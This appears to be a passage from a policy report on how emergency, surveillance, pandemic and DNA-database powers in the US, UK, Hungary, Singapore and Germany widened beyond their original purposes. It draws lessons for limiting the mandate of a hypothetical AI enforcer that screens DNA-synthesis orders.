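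On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held six to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The question was whether a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that people don't normally use the word that way, and that the government could not identify any statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. The same clause of the Act has eight other verbs, including "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", and none allows the president to raise revenue. The clause also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would make part of the Act unconstitutional.

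The government argued that a president who may ban imports must also be allowed the milder step of charging a duty on them. The Court replied that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the Act's other powers. Koops's definition of function creep relies on the same distinction between kind and degree.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh made a serious case in dissent that tariffs are an ordinary way to control imports. In 1975 an appeals court had read the same words in an earlier law as allowing some tariffs, and Congress reused those words two years later. Roberts and two other justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before they accept that an old law contains a vast new power. The doctrine is more or less a rule against mission creep by reinterpretation. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supported it, warned that without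 such a rule Congress might find the powers it delegates "almost impossible" to retrieve. But the other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case, so the doctrine did not become part of the binding decision.

### How much of a brake was the Court?

Trump ended the tariffs that depended on the 1977 Act and turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary surcharge on imports to deal with balance-of-payments deficits. No president had used Section 122 for tariffs before Trump's second term either. The administration again cited the trade deficit, although its lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that Section 122 had no "obvious application" to that problem. Trump also kept using the 1977 Act to suspend the duty-free entry of parcels worth up to $800. On 24 March, a month after losing the case, he renewed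 the trade-deficit emergency for another year.

The ruling therefore removed one power but left the emergency in place. It still restricted the government, because Section 122 limits a surcharge to 15% and 150 days, while the power the government had claimed under the 1977 Act had no ceiling or fixed end.

But the ruling came 384 days after Trump announced the first tariffs and 324 days after he announced the worldwide ones. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025, but they suspended their decisions during the appeals, so importers kept paying. The Supreme Court did not decide whether importers would get refunds. A similar delay would matter even more to a laboratory that the DNA-synthesis enforcer had wrongly closed, because the laboratory could well go bankrupt before winning its case.

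The Court also decided only what a president may do in an emergency, not whether one existed. According to Diamond, judges often treat whether an emergency exists as a political question unsuitable for courts. This leaves a large gap in judicial review, because a declaration gives the president access to nearly 100 legal provisions that have no other meaningful condition. On his first day back in office, Trump declared an emergency over insufficient energy production. Federal agencies have relied on it to stop coal plants from retiring and to cut back environmental reviews, even though the administration has also tried to block wind farms. The declaration also let Trump waive limits on his power to direct investment in industry under the Defense Production Act. That waiver requires only a national emergency, so a court has almost no standard for reviewing it.

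Presidents are using emergency powers more. A New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term from 1981 to early 2025, and that Trump declared as many in the first month of his second term. Diamond, who wants judges to intervene more, counted emergency orders that do not use the 1977 Act and found that Trump issued roughly as many in one year as any other recent president had during their entire time in office. The count is crude because it includes any order that contains the word "emergency", but that can't explain all of such a large increase.

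Judges sometimes examine the facts. A judge Trump had appointed blocked him from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding his assessment of the situation "simply untethered to facts". The Supreme Court has also restrained presidents of both parties. It struck down Biden's attempt to use the Covid-19 emergency to cancel more than $400 billion of student debt.

The tariff case was still unusually easy for a court to take on. Nobody expected a catastrophe if the tariffs stopped, so the judges had little reason for the deference that Vermeule describes. The importers also knew what the government had done to them and what it had cost, and they could afford lawyers. People under secret surveillance usually don't know they have anything to challenge.

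## What became of the surveillance powers created after 2001?

Two of the best-known surveillance powers that the United States created after September 11 now also serve other purposes, including drug enforcement. A third remained limited to terrorism, but until Congress ended it, the government used it to collect the phone records of millions of people who were not suspected of anything. The American and British governments have also applied the word "terrorist" to new kinds of groups, which extends every power that depends on that label.

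### Secret searches, mostly for drugs

Police who search a home normally have to tell the owner at the time. Section 213 of the Patriot Act of 2001 lets a judge postpone the notice, so agents can search while nobody is home and tell the owner weeks or months later. Supporters argued that a terrorist who learned of a search would flee or warn others.

Investigators made 47 delayed-notice searches between September 2001 and April 2003, according to Common Dreams (2014). The official count of requests to the courts rose from 3,970 in 2010 to 11,129 in 2013. Of the 2013 requests, 9,401 (84%) were for drug cases and 51 (0.5%) were for terrorism. The tables in U.S. Courts' *Delayed Notice Search Warrant* series also count requests to extend an existing delay, which makes the growth look steeper than it was. But the extension requests can't explain why terrorism accounts for so little of the total.

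Section 213 has always covered every federal offence, as Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* points out, so its purpose has widened only in comparison with what supporters told the public. The Justice Department told a senator in October 2003 that it had used the section in nonviolent cases unrelated to terrorism. Some federal courts had allowed delayed notice even before 2001. The section's text was much broader than the danger that got it passed, as was also true of the British order that froze Icelandic funds.

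In 2006 legislators required annual figures on Section 213 searches and normally limited the first delay in notice to 30 days, but they still allowed the power to be used in drug cases. There is a reasonable case for that, since drug dealers destroy evidence too and a judge still has to approve each search. Section 213 has no expiry date and remains in force.

### How "relevant" came to cover millions of phones

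Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to order a business to hand over records. From 2006 the records had to be "relevant" to an authorised investigation of terrorism or spying. In May 2006 the court ordered certain phone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) nearly all their call records, which show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Most people would take "relevant" to mean something much narrower, such as a suspect's hotel bills. The NSA had been collecting call records since 2001 on the president's authority alone.

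The government argued that because terrorists use phones, the NSA could find unknown terrorists by tracing calls outwards from a known suspect's number. But the NSA could not tell in advance which records it would need, and phone companies might delete old ones. The government therefore considered the whole collection relevant, because it contained relevant records that the NSA could not find without the rest. On this reasoning, no record can be ruled out as irrelevant before it is searched, so the relevance requirement does not limit which records the NSA can collect.

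Judges renewed the order about every ninety days, according to the blog post *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). In August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press, the court wrote its first full opinion explaining why the statute allowed it.

The targets widened from suspects to almost any customer of the phone companies, and the threshold for collecting a record nearly disappeared, but the purpose hardly changed. Analysts were allowed to search the records only from a number they had reason to link to terrorism, although there were some serious compliance failures. They used about 300 such numbers in 2012. Each search could still cover many people, because it included the suspect's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those people. If everyone had 100 contacts with no overlap, one search would cover a million numbers.

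This is more encouraging for an AI enforcer than it may look, because for years the NSA roughly kept to a limit on what it looked for while holding records on millions of people. The DNA-synthesis enforcer has to read every order, so its limits would also have to apply to what it looks for.

The programme achieved very little, though. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported no case in which it had directly helped to discover an unknown terrorist plot, according to extracts on Free Government Information, a website run by librarians. The board knew of one case in which the records had arguably identified an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack. Three of the five members concluded that section 215 did not authorise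 the programme and that the government should end it. The other two, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the legal reading reasonable and wanted to keep the programme with more safeguards.

Terrorism, unlike an existential threat, is common enough that a lack of successes counts against a programme meant to prevent it. The board had also examined the cases that officials themselves put forward.

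In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 had never allowed bulk collection. Congress banned it the next month, and the NSA stopped in November. Under a narrower replacement, the phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for those connected with a particular number. The NSA abandoned that program in 2019, and section 215 lapsed in March 2020.

### How section 702 took on drugs and travellers

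Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, gives the government access to the content of messages. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of foreign intelligence they want. The surveillance court reviews these certifications, along with the rules for choosing targets and handling data, but does not approve each target. NSA analysts choose foreigners who they believe are abroad and likely to have intelligence of one of those kinds. The government then makes American companies hand over messages to and from the target's email address or phone number.

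The target has to be foreign, but the other people in the conversation can be American. If the NSA targets an arms dealer in Dubai who emails a shipping agent in Baltimore, the government also obtains the agent's emails without a warrant. The NSA may not target the dealer to get at the agent, but once the government has the emails, the FBI can search them for the agent by name. In 2024, the FBI made 5,518 searches for Americans and others in the United States (Newsday, 2025).

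Section 702 has always covered more than terrorism, because the law's definition of foreign intelligence includes weapons proliferation, spying and anything necessary to national defence or the conduct of foreign affairs. But its use has grown, from about 89,000 targets in 2013 to about 269,000 in 2023, according to government reports.

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for two years and widened it through the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. The definition of foreign intelligence now includes information on the international production, distribution and financing of opioids, cocaine and other drugs that drive overdose deaths. The 2024 Act also requires procedures that let officials search messages already collected under Section 702 to vet all foreigners whom the government is processing for travel to the United States.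 Orozco (2024), in *Congress Expands Warrantless Surveillance of Immigrants Traveling to the US*, sees this as a vast expansion of warrantless surveillance.

The drug clause changed only the purpose of the power, while vetting also changed the threshold, because a student who applies for a visa may be searched for without being suspected of anything. Vetting is also a good example of Volokh's cost-lowering slope, since the messages are already stored.

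Defenders of section 702 have much better evidence than defenders of the phone programme had. Six months after condemning that programme, PCLOB examined section 702 and counted about thirty cases in which surveillance under it had first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots. Officials most often cite the case of Najibullah Zazi. In September 2009, while monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, the NSA intercepted a message from someone in the United States urgently seeking advice on making explosives. The FBI traced the message to Zazi, in Colorado, who was preparing with two friends to bomb the New York subway.

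Critics reply that the government already knew the courier's address and could have obtained an individual court order for it. That may be true of Zazi, but a system that required a separate order for each of 269,000 foreigners would be very different and would probably miss some plots. The cases are good evidence for using section 702 against terrorists, but they aren't evidence about whether it should help to screen students. Section 702 lapsed in 2026.

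### Drug cartels as terrorists

Some powers widen when officials add a name to a list. Under a 1996 law, the US secretary of state may designate a foreign group as a terrorist organisation if it engages in terrorism and threatens Americans or national security. Banks must then freeze its funds, its members may not enter the country, and anyone who knowingly gives it material support faces up to 20 years in prison.

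In February 2025 the State Department designated eight Latin American criminal groups as terrorist organizations, including the Sinaloa cartel and the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The legal definition of terrorist activity excludes the use of guns or bombs "for mere personal monetary gain", which seems to describe much of what drug cartels do. But it covers hostage-taking and assassination with no such exception, so the designations are at least legally arguable. They widened the range of groups that counterterrorism powers can target and, in effect, the purpose of those powers.

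In September 2025, the US military began destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs. The Coast Guard used to stop such boats and arrest the crews. CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026) counted at least 231 deaths in 69 strikes by 20 September 2026. Strikes then became less frequent, but the military killed six more people on 30 November in the 73rd strike it has disclosed. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) gives the Associated Press's total of at least 246 dead. The military called the six "narco-terrorists" but did not name them or give their nationality.

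The 1996 law does not authorise killing members of a designated group. The administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels, whose drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and that it may therefore treat the crews as enemy fighters. Many specialists in the law of war answer that selling drugs is a crime, not an armed attack. The administration set out its legal reasoning in a classified opinion. Congress has not authorised the campaign, although the Senate voted 51 to 48 in October 2025 to reject an attempt to stop it.

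### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, which slightly predates the September 11 attacks, defines terrorism as using or threatening certain kinds of action to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. These kinds of action include "serious damage to property". The home secretary may ban a group that is "concerned in terrorism" if both Houses of Parliament agree. Inviting support for a banned group carries up to 14 years in prison, and displaying a sign that suggests support for it up to six months.

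Palestine Action is a protest group that mainly attacks the premises of Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, and of businesses connected with it. In June 2025 its activists broke into an air force base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint on two military aircraft. The home secretary, Yvette Cooper, confirmed the same day that she would ban the group. Officials had concluded that three earlier attacks, in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol, caused enough damage to count as terrorism. They had also told her they knew of no previous ban based on damage to property, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). The definition of terrorism in the Terrorism Act 2000 had covered serious property damage for 25 years, but the government was now using that part of it to ban a group.

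In 2025, the police made 2,779 arrests for offences linked to the ban on Palestine Action and 255 other terrorism arrests, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Latest terrorism-related arrest data released*. By March 2026, support for the group accounted for 43% of all terrorism arrests in Britain since September 11, 2001 (The National, 2026). These figures partly reflect a protest tactic, because a campaign group has provoked mass arrests to get the ban reversed. Even so, the ban has mostly led to the arrest of people who expressed support for Palestine Action, and the police could already bring criminal damage charges for attacks on factories.

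Huda Ammori, a co-founder of Palestine Action, challenged the ban and won in February 2026. In the Divisional Court's *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the judges accepted that the group promoted its cause through crime, but noted that very few of its actions amounted to terrorism. They found that the ban was disproportionate and that Cooper had broken her own published policy. The policy lists five factors, such as the scale of a group's activities and the threat it poses, and allows for others. Cooper had counted the extra powers a ban would give the police against the group in favour of the ban. The judges said this could not be a reason for banning Palestine Action in particular, because it was true of every group she could ban.

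In June the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on both points. It stressed that the group worked in secret cells, that its manual encouraged members to damage targets "without restraint" and that its attacks were becoming more serious. It also held that the home secretary was better placed than judges to assess the risk, and that her policy was never meant to limit which factors she could consider. Green (2026) argues in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that an already broad law now comes with equally broad powers for ministers.

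Whether or not the Divisional Court read the policy correctly, it identified a problem with keeping a mandate narrow. Extra powers are nearly always useful to the police, so if usefulness counts as a reason for granting them, a minister will nearly always have one. The treaty body behind the DNA-synthesis enforcer could justify almost any extension in the same way.

The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Ammori)* (2026) will not settle that question. The court agreed to consider only whether the ban on Palestine Action is compatible with freedom of expression and assembly, and declined to hear the argument about the policy. It heard the case on 4 and 5 November and had not ruled by early December, so the ban remains in force. Gaydio reports that more than 2,000 criminal cases are waiting for the result. *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action* (Keenan and Smith, 2026) explains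 that if the ban was unlawful, the charges of supporting the group will have no legal basis.

### Who approved the wider uses?

| Wider use | What widened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Section 213 searches for drugs | Purpose | Congress, in the original text |
| Bulk phone records under section 215 | Targets, threshold | A secret court, in 2006 |
| Section 702 for drug trafficking | Purpose | Congress, in 2024 |
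| Section 702 for vetting travellers | Purpose, threshold | Congress, in 2024 |
| Cartels as terrorist organisations | Purpose, targets | The State Department, publicly |
| Lethal strikes on boats | Means | The president, relying on a classified opinion |
| Ban on Palestine Action | Targets, threshold | The home secretary and Parliament |

Defenders can fairly say that legislatures voted openly for most of these extensions. The House of Representatives held separate votes on the drug and vetting clauses of the 2024 Act, and the Senate passed the whole Act by 60 votes to 34, as ProPublica's *H.R.7888* (2024) records. The House of Commons approved the Palestine Action ban by 385 votes to 26, according to UnHerd (2026).

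However, a vote can be weaker evidence of informed approval than it looks. The order that banned Palestine Action also banned a neo-Nazi network and a Russian white supremacist group, so members of Parliament had to accept or reject all three bans together. The 2024 Act required more kinds of company to help with section 702 collection, after secret rulings that one company did not have to. Supporters of that clause could not say publicly what kind of company it was meant to cover. Congress renewed section 215 in 2011, while the phone programme was running. The government argued that this amounted to approval of the programme, but the appeals court said Congress could not have approved something that many of its members, and the whole public, did not know about.

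Bulk phone collection is the only one of these wider uses that the government has clearly given up, and the only one that depended on a secret reading of a public law. It ran in secret for seven years under the court's orders, then ended little more than two years after the leak. A wider use approved by an open vote is harder to end this way, because opponents can no longer argue that nobody agreed to it and have to persuade a majority that it was a mistake.

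## Were pandemic powers and data handed back?

Most governments gave up the powers over daily life they took during the Covid-19 pandemic, usually within two or three years. The powers that lasted longest were mostly ones governments also found useful for other purposes, such as turning away migrants. What happened to the data from contact-tracing apps depended largely on whether anyone besides the phone's owner could read it.

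### How the restrictions ended

The V-Dem Institute, a research centre that measures democracy, tracked violations of democratic standards in the emergency measures of 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. Violations included discrimination, abusive enforcement, limits on the press and measures with no time limit. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) counted 37 countries with major violations in the second quarter of 2020 and 19 a year later, while the number with no violations doubled from 17 to 34. Violations stayed high in the Middle East and North Africa and in Asia and the Pacific. These figures count violations rather than powers, so a country could keep a lockdown law and still score well. They also end before the pandemic did.

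Many governments put time limits on their pandemic powers from the start. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023), which covers about 48 jurisdictions, found that most emergency declarations expired automatically, as did a large majority of special Covid laws. But in January 2021 more than a third of countries had set no clear time limit on their restrictions, according to the New Statesman (2021).

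All 50 American states declared emergencies in early 2020. Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022) found that half were still under one two years later, including 12 of the 14 states that Democrats fully controlled but only 8 of the 23 that Republicans did. *State Emergency Declarations* (White, Wells and colleagues, 2023) reports that none were left by May 2023. So party politics affected how long the emergencies lasted, but they ended in every state. In some places, health officials were left with less power than they had before the pandemic. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening public health authority, according to Kaiser Health News.

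Most border rules ended too. By August 2023, 148 countries did not require vaccination for entry and 8 still did, according to *Additional health measures in relation to the COVID-19 outbreak* (2023).

### A health order at the Mexican border

On 20 March 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a public health law from 1944 to let border officers expel people who arrived without papers, usually with no chance to apply for asylum. The order became known as Title 42, after the part of the US legal code that contains the law. Its stated aim was to keep the virus out of crowded border stations. Officers carried out about 2.8 million expulsions in three years, although many people were expelled more than once.

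Some officials had wanted a power like this before the pandemic. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier looked for ways to use health powers at the border, citing mumps and flu. In Tushnet's terms, the emergency seems to have loosened a political constraint at least as much as it gave officials new information.

The Biden administration kept the order for over a year, then announced in April 2022 that public health no longer required it. A group of states sued, mainly over the cost of more migrants. A federal judge in Louisiana kept the order in force because the CDC had not consulted the public before ending it, though the CDC had not done so before issuing it either. In December 2022 the Supreme Court also left the order in place temporarily, over the objection of Justice Gorsuch, who wrote that "the current border crisis is not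 a COVID crisis".

Title 42 finally ended when the public health emergency it depended on expired. In January 2023 the administration had announced that the Covid emergencies would end on 11 May, as BusinessWorld reported. A new rule that restricted asylum by other means took effect when Title 42 ended.

### Hungary's six-year emergency

Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" on 11 March 2020, which let it override acts of Parliament by decree. Apart from a break between June and November 2020, the country stayed under a state of danger until May 2026.

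Horváth (2026), in *Government by Decree*, examined the 1,081 emergency decrees Hungary's government issued up to the end of 2024 and found more than a hundred with no discernible link to the pandemic or the war in Ukraine, the two official reasons for the emergency. One cut the tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27% to 5%, citing the war. A more serious one, in February 2022, restricted teachers' right to strike, citing the pandemic. Another, in April 2023, allowed officials to hold public hearings without the public present, when residents of some towns were opposing battery factories.

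A hundred decrees is only about a tenth of the emergency decrees, and the government issued fewer of these as each crisis eased. They made up more than half of all government decrees in the first wave of the pandemic and less than 20% in the last nine months of 2024. But the other nine-tenths are hard to check, because the law on emergency decrees covers almost any subject and Horváth found published explanations for only ten of them.

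The government also used the pandemic emergency to respond to the war in Ukraine. The emergency was still in force when Russia invaded in February 2022. Of the 44 emergency decrees the government issued over the next three months, at least two-thirds dealt with the war, although their legal basis was the virus. Horváth thinks many of these measures, such as help for refugees, were legitimate in themselves. In May, Parliament amended the constitution to permit a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country, and the government declared one the same day. It carried 37 of the pandemic decrees over into the new emergency.

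Hungary's parliament repeatedly extended the state of danger, most recently by 127 votes to 56, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025). Daily News Hungary's *Hungary to tighten emergency powers as constitutional changes take effect* reports that under a stricter rule, in force from 1 January 2026, the government needed a two-thirds majority and could override laws only for a fixed period. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, said this changed nothing in practice because the government already had two-thirds of the seats, according to eucrim's *Hungary* (2026).

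Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party lost the election in April 2026, and his outgoing government let the emergency expire on 13 May. The winner, Péter Magyar, had asked for it to continue until the end of the month because about 160 emergency decrees were still in force and he feared legal chaos if they all lapsed at once. According to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026), the new parliament used its first sitting to turn the decrees, including caps on fuel prices and a pause in loan repayments for farmers hit by frost or drought, into ordinary law. After six years, so many people relied on the decrees that even the emergency's opponents could not just let them lapse.

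Hungary has also had a separate "state of crisis caused by mass migration" since 2016. Magyar's government extended it in September 2026 to the end of the year, although Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) says the conditions that could justify it are absent.

### Two ways to record a meeting

Singapore launched a contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020 and later handed out small tokens that did the same job. When two users came near each other, their devices exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth and stored them for 25 days. Users could not tell whose codes they had received, but the health ministry could match each one to a registered person. If a user tested positive, the ministry collected the log from their device and called the people it identified.

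In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's TraceTogether program, said its data was "purely for contact tracing. Period." On 4 January 2021, when more than three-quarters of residents had joined, another minister told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them demand evidence for any criminal investigation. Balakrishnan said the police had used the Code to seek the data once, in a murder case, and that he had not thought of the Code when he gave his assurance. If so, nobody decided to widen the program's purpose, because an existing police power covered the data from the start.

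In February 2021 Singapore's Parliament restricted police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and the gravest drug trafficking. Officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. The law was narrower than the Code, but it also approved a use that the minister had ruled out. A few months later, Western Australia's parliament instead banned police from using records from its check-in app, after learning that they had obtained some for criminal investigations. Singapore closed its system in February 2023 and said it had deleted the records, except those connected with one murder case.

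In May 2020 Apple and Google released a different design, called exposure notification, which health agencies could build into their own apps. It works as follows:

1. Each phone generates a random key every day and uses it to produce a series of short codes, switching to a new code about every 15 minutes.
2. The phone broadcasts its current code over Bluetooth. Nearby phones store the code for 14 days, along with the strength of the signal.
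3. A user who tests positive can agree to upload their own recent daily keys. The phone does not upload the codes it has received from others.
4. A server publishes these keys. Every other phone downloads them, works out which codes they would have produced and looks for those codes in its own memory.
5. If a phone finds a match that was close enough for long enough, it warns its owner.

The server therefore holds only random keys from people who tested positive. It has no record of who met whom, so the police cannot demand one. They could seize somebody's phone, but the log on it is a list of codes without names. In 2021 researchers found that Android phones were copying some of the codes into system logs that certain preinstalled apps could read, but there was still no central list of contacts.

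Apple and Google also enforced limits on how governments used the design. In April 2021 the two companies, rather than Parliament, blocked an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to share the venues they had visited. Health officials could reasonably call the update an improvement in contact tracing, but it was also a new use of location data.

Singapore and Europe differ in much more than their apps, so Germany, which used both kinds of system at once, is a better comparison. Luca, a private app, replaced restaurants' paper guest lists. It encrypted the record of each visit so that the venue and the local health office had to unlock it together, and German law forbade any use other than contact tracing. In November 2021 a man fell after leaving a pub in Mainz and later died. The police wanted witnesses, so the health office asked the pub to release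 its guest data as if someone there had been infected, and the police contacted 21 people. Prosecutors later admitted they had no legal basis for this and apologised.

Germany's official Corona-Warn-App used the Apple and Google design, and from April 2021 people could also use it to check in at venues. It kept no central record of their names, so the Mainz police could not have obtained a guest list from it. Luca relied on a legal ban and two separate keys, and neither safeguard worked because both keyholders were willing to help investigate a death.

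### What health officials gave up

Under the decentralised design, a health office cannot see who received a warning, call them or check that they stayed at home. It also cannot learn from the app that forty infections came from the same nightclub. Singapore's officials could follow up each contact, and the government said its digital tools, which included a check-in system, had cut the time to find and quarantine close contacts from four days to less than a day and a half.

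Epidemiologists led by Chris Wymant estimated that the decentralised app for England and Wales still prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in the last three months of 2020. The two figures come from different methods, and the gap between them is a fair measure of the uncertainty. A centralised app might have prevented more, or fewer if people who distrusted it had refused to install it.

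A contact-tracing app can work without names more easily than an AI enforcer could. The app only has to warn people, who then decide for themselves what to do. The DNA-synthesis enforcer has to stop a dangerous order even if the buyer objects, and the authorities will want to know who the buyer is. It could keep buyers anonymous only when their orders are harmless.

### Why some powers lasted

Lockdowns and school closures burdened nearly every voter every day. Politicians could therefore also lose votes by keeping the restrictions, which weakened the fear of blame that Givens describes. Title 42 and Hungary's migration emergency mainly burdened foreigners who could not vote, so politicians faced much less pressure to end them.

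Whether a power lasted also depended on its legal basis. Title 42 survived a direct attempt to revoke it but ended with the public health emergency it depended on. Hungary's decrees would have lapsed with the state of danger if Parliament had not given them a separate basis in ordinary law.

Powers were also more likely to last, or to spread, when another agency wanted them. Border officials had a use for expulsions and the police for contact logs, but school closures were of little use to anyone except health officials. These explanations overlap, and it is unclear from a handful of well-known cases which matters most. TraceTogether suggests that usefulness to the police is not always decisive. The police had a legal right to some of the data, yet the government closed the system within about two years of granting that right. By then most residents had spent months scanning in to enter shops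 and offices, and the law required the government to delete the data once it was no longer needed for the pandemic.

The DNA-synthesis enforcer would be more like Title 42 than a lockdown. Most voters never order synthetic DNA, so they would hardly notice the burdens it imposed. A treaty would give it a permanent legal basis, and drug agencies would want its data.

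## How did DNA and biometric databases gain new uses?

A DNA profile identifies the same person for life, whereas a contact-tracing log is of little use after a few weeks. A government that collects DNA, fingerprints or photographs for one purpose can therefore put them to a new use decades later.

### From sex offenders to immigration detainees

The FBI's Combined DNA Index System, or CODIS, compares DNA from crime scenes with DNA from known people. Each profile records the lengths of repeated sequences at 20 places in the genome. States began taking samples in the 1980s from people convicted of certain sexual and other violent crimes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DNA Testing in Criminal Justice* (2016). The FBI linked the state databases into a national index in 1998. Over the following decade, Congress and many states extended collection to people convicted of lesser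 crimes, and then to people who had been arrested but not convicted.

Congress opened the database to immigration detainees with the DNA Fingerprint Act of 2005, passed as part of a long bill on violence against women. The FBI describes the Act as a mandate to collect DNA from non-citizens in federal detention, but Holtzman (2026), in *The Fourth Amendment's Failure to Protect Against Mass DNA Collection*, calls its language permissive. For years the difference hardly mattered, because a regulation let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) exempt many detainees on practical grounds. The Justice Department removed that exemption in 2020.

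CODIS held 23,212 detainee profiles in August 2016 and 3,345,692 in December 2025, according to figures researchers have added to Georgetown Law's *Raiding the Genome* (2024). By December 2025, detainees made up about one in eight people in the national index. Georgetown puts the share at more than 17%, apparently because it leaves arrestees out of the total.

The index gained 995,123 detainee profiles in 2025, and Georgetown concludes that the government now takes DNA from nearly a million detainees a year. That estimate is probably too high. In its latest budget request, the FBI (2026) reported a backlog of 1.8 million unprocessed samples in late 2024, and said that new samples then fell to about 40,000 a month as border arrests declined. At that rate, only about 480,000 samples would have arrived in a year, so roughly half of the new profiles probably came from people whom agents had swabbed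 earlier. The FBI has since cleared the backlog, according to *FBI clears 1.8 million sample DNA backlog* (Kimery, 2026). Georgetown's projection that DHS may have supplied more than a third of the index by 2030 assumes that the pace of 2025 will continue, which now looks doubtful.

Officials have also gone beyond their own rules. DHS documents describe routine DNA collection as starting at age 14, but Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* reports that border officers sent DNA profiles of 492 younger children, including a four-year-old, to the FBI between January 2025 and January 2026. Georgetown Law's *New analysis reveals Customs & Border Patrol took DNA* (2025) reports that border officers also took DNA from more than 2,000 US citizens between 2020 and 2024.

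The legal defence of taking DNA without a warrant depends on what the DNA is for. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Supreme Court allowed police to swab people arrested for serious crimes, largely because it accepted that DNA, like fingerprints, helps to identify a suspect. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the police already knew who King was and wanted to find out what else he had done. The immigration programme supports Scalia's reading. In March 2025 a lawyer at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wrote that the "primary purpose" of the power to take DNA was to build a national database for solving crimes. *He Was Leaving the U.S. CBP Demanded His DNA Anyway* (Mohamed, 2026) describes a man whom the government prosecuted for refusing a swab after border agents had verified his fingerprints, passport and national identity card.

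Four people arrested by federal agents around protests outside an ICE detention centre near Chicago are challenging the collection of their DNA. Prosecutors never charged some of them and dropped the charges against others, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Briggs v. Mullin*. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. DHS has also proposed taking DNA from visa and work permit applicants and from the citizens who sponsor them. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, warned that the rule would let DHS keep the data indefinitely and share it with other agencies.

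### How many crimes does the database solve?

In ISHI's *CODIS and NDIS Update 2026* (2026), a notice for a forensic science conference, the FBI's custodian of the national DNA index credits CODIS with aiding over 776,000 investigations. The FBI's *NDIS Statistics* (2012) defines an aided investigation as one in which CODIS "added value", so the figure is a count of many useful leads, not of solved crimes. In Indiana the database has linked 10,512 cases to a potential suspect, according to the Indiana State Police's *Combined DNA Index System (CODIS) Statistics* (2026). These include 356 homicides and similar cases and 2,169 sexual assaults, but more than half are burglaries and thefts. The database's founders had other crimes in mind, but burglary victims are unlikely to object to this wider use.

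DNA databases may also deter crime. The economists Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø studied a large expansion of Denmark's database and estimated that adding people to it cut their reoffending in the following year by up to 42%.

Critics who accept all this can still ask what the latest million profiles contribute. A rough comparison is possible using the older counts that Pryor, Ranka and colleagues (2025) collected in *National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025*.

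| | December 2000 | December 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles of known people | 441,181 | 11.4 million | 26.5 million |
| Crime-scene profiles | 21,625 | 446,689 | 1.48 million |
| Investigations aided | 1,573 | 190,560 | 776,000 |
| Investigations aided per 100 crime-scene profiles | 7 | 43 | 52 |

Between 2000 and 2012 the database added 11 million people, and the number of investigations aided per 100 crime-scene profiles rose by 36. It then added another 15 million people, and the number rose by only 9. The measure is crude, because it also depends on which evidence laboratories choose to upload. But one would expect diminishing returns if police began with the people most likely to offend again. The Danish result doesn't settle the matter for immigration detainees, because it concerns people the police had charged with crimes. The FBI says recent collection is producing more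 matches, but its budget request doesn't include a number.

### Britain deletes 1.7 million profiles

Britain set up its national DNA database in 1995. At first, the police had to destroy the DNA of anyone who was acquitted. Parliament dropped that duty in 2001, after a rape case and a murder case in which the crucial matches came from samples the police should have destroyed. From 2004, police in England and Wales could take DNA from anyone they arrested for a recordable offence, a category that includes many minor crimes, and keep it indefinitely.

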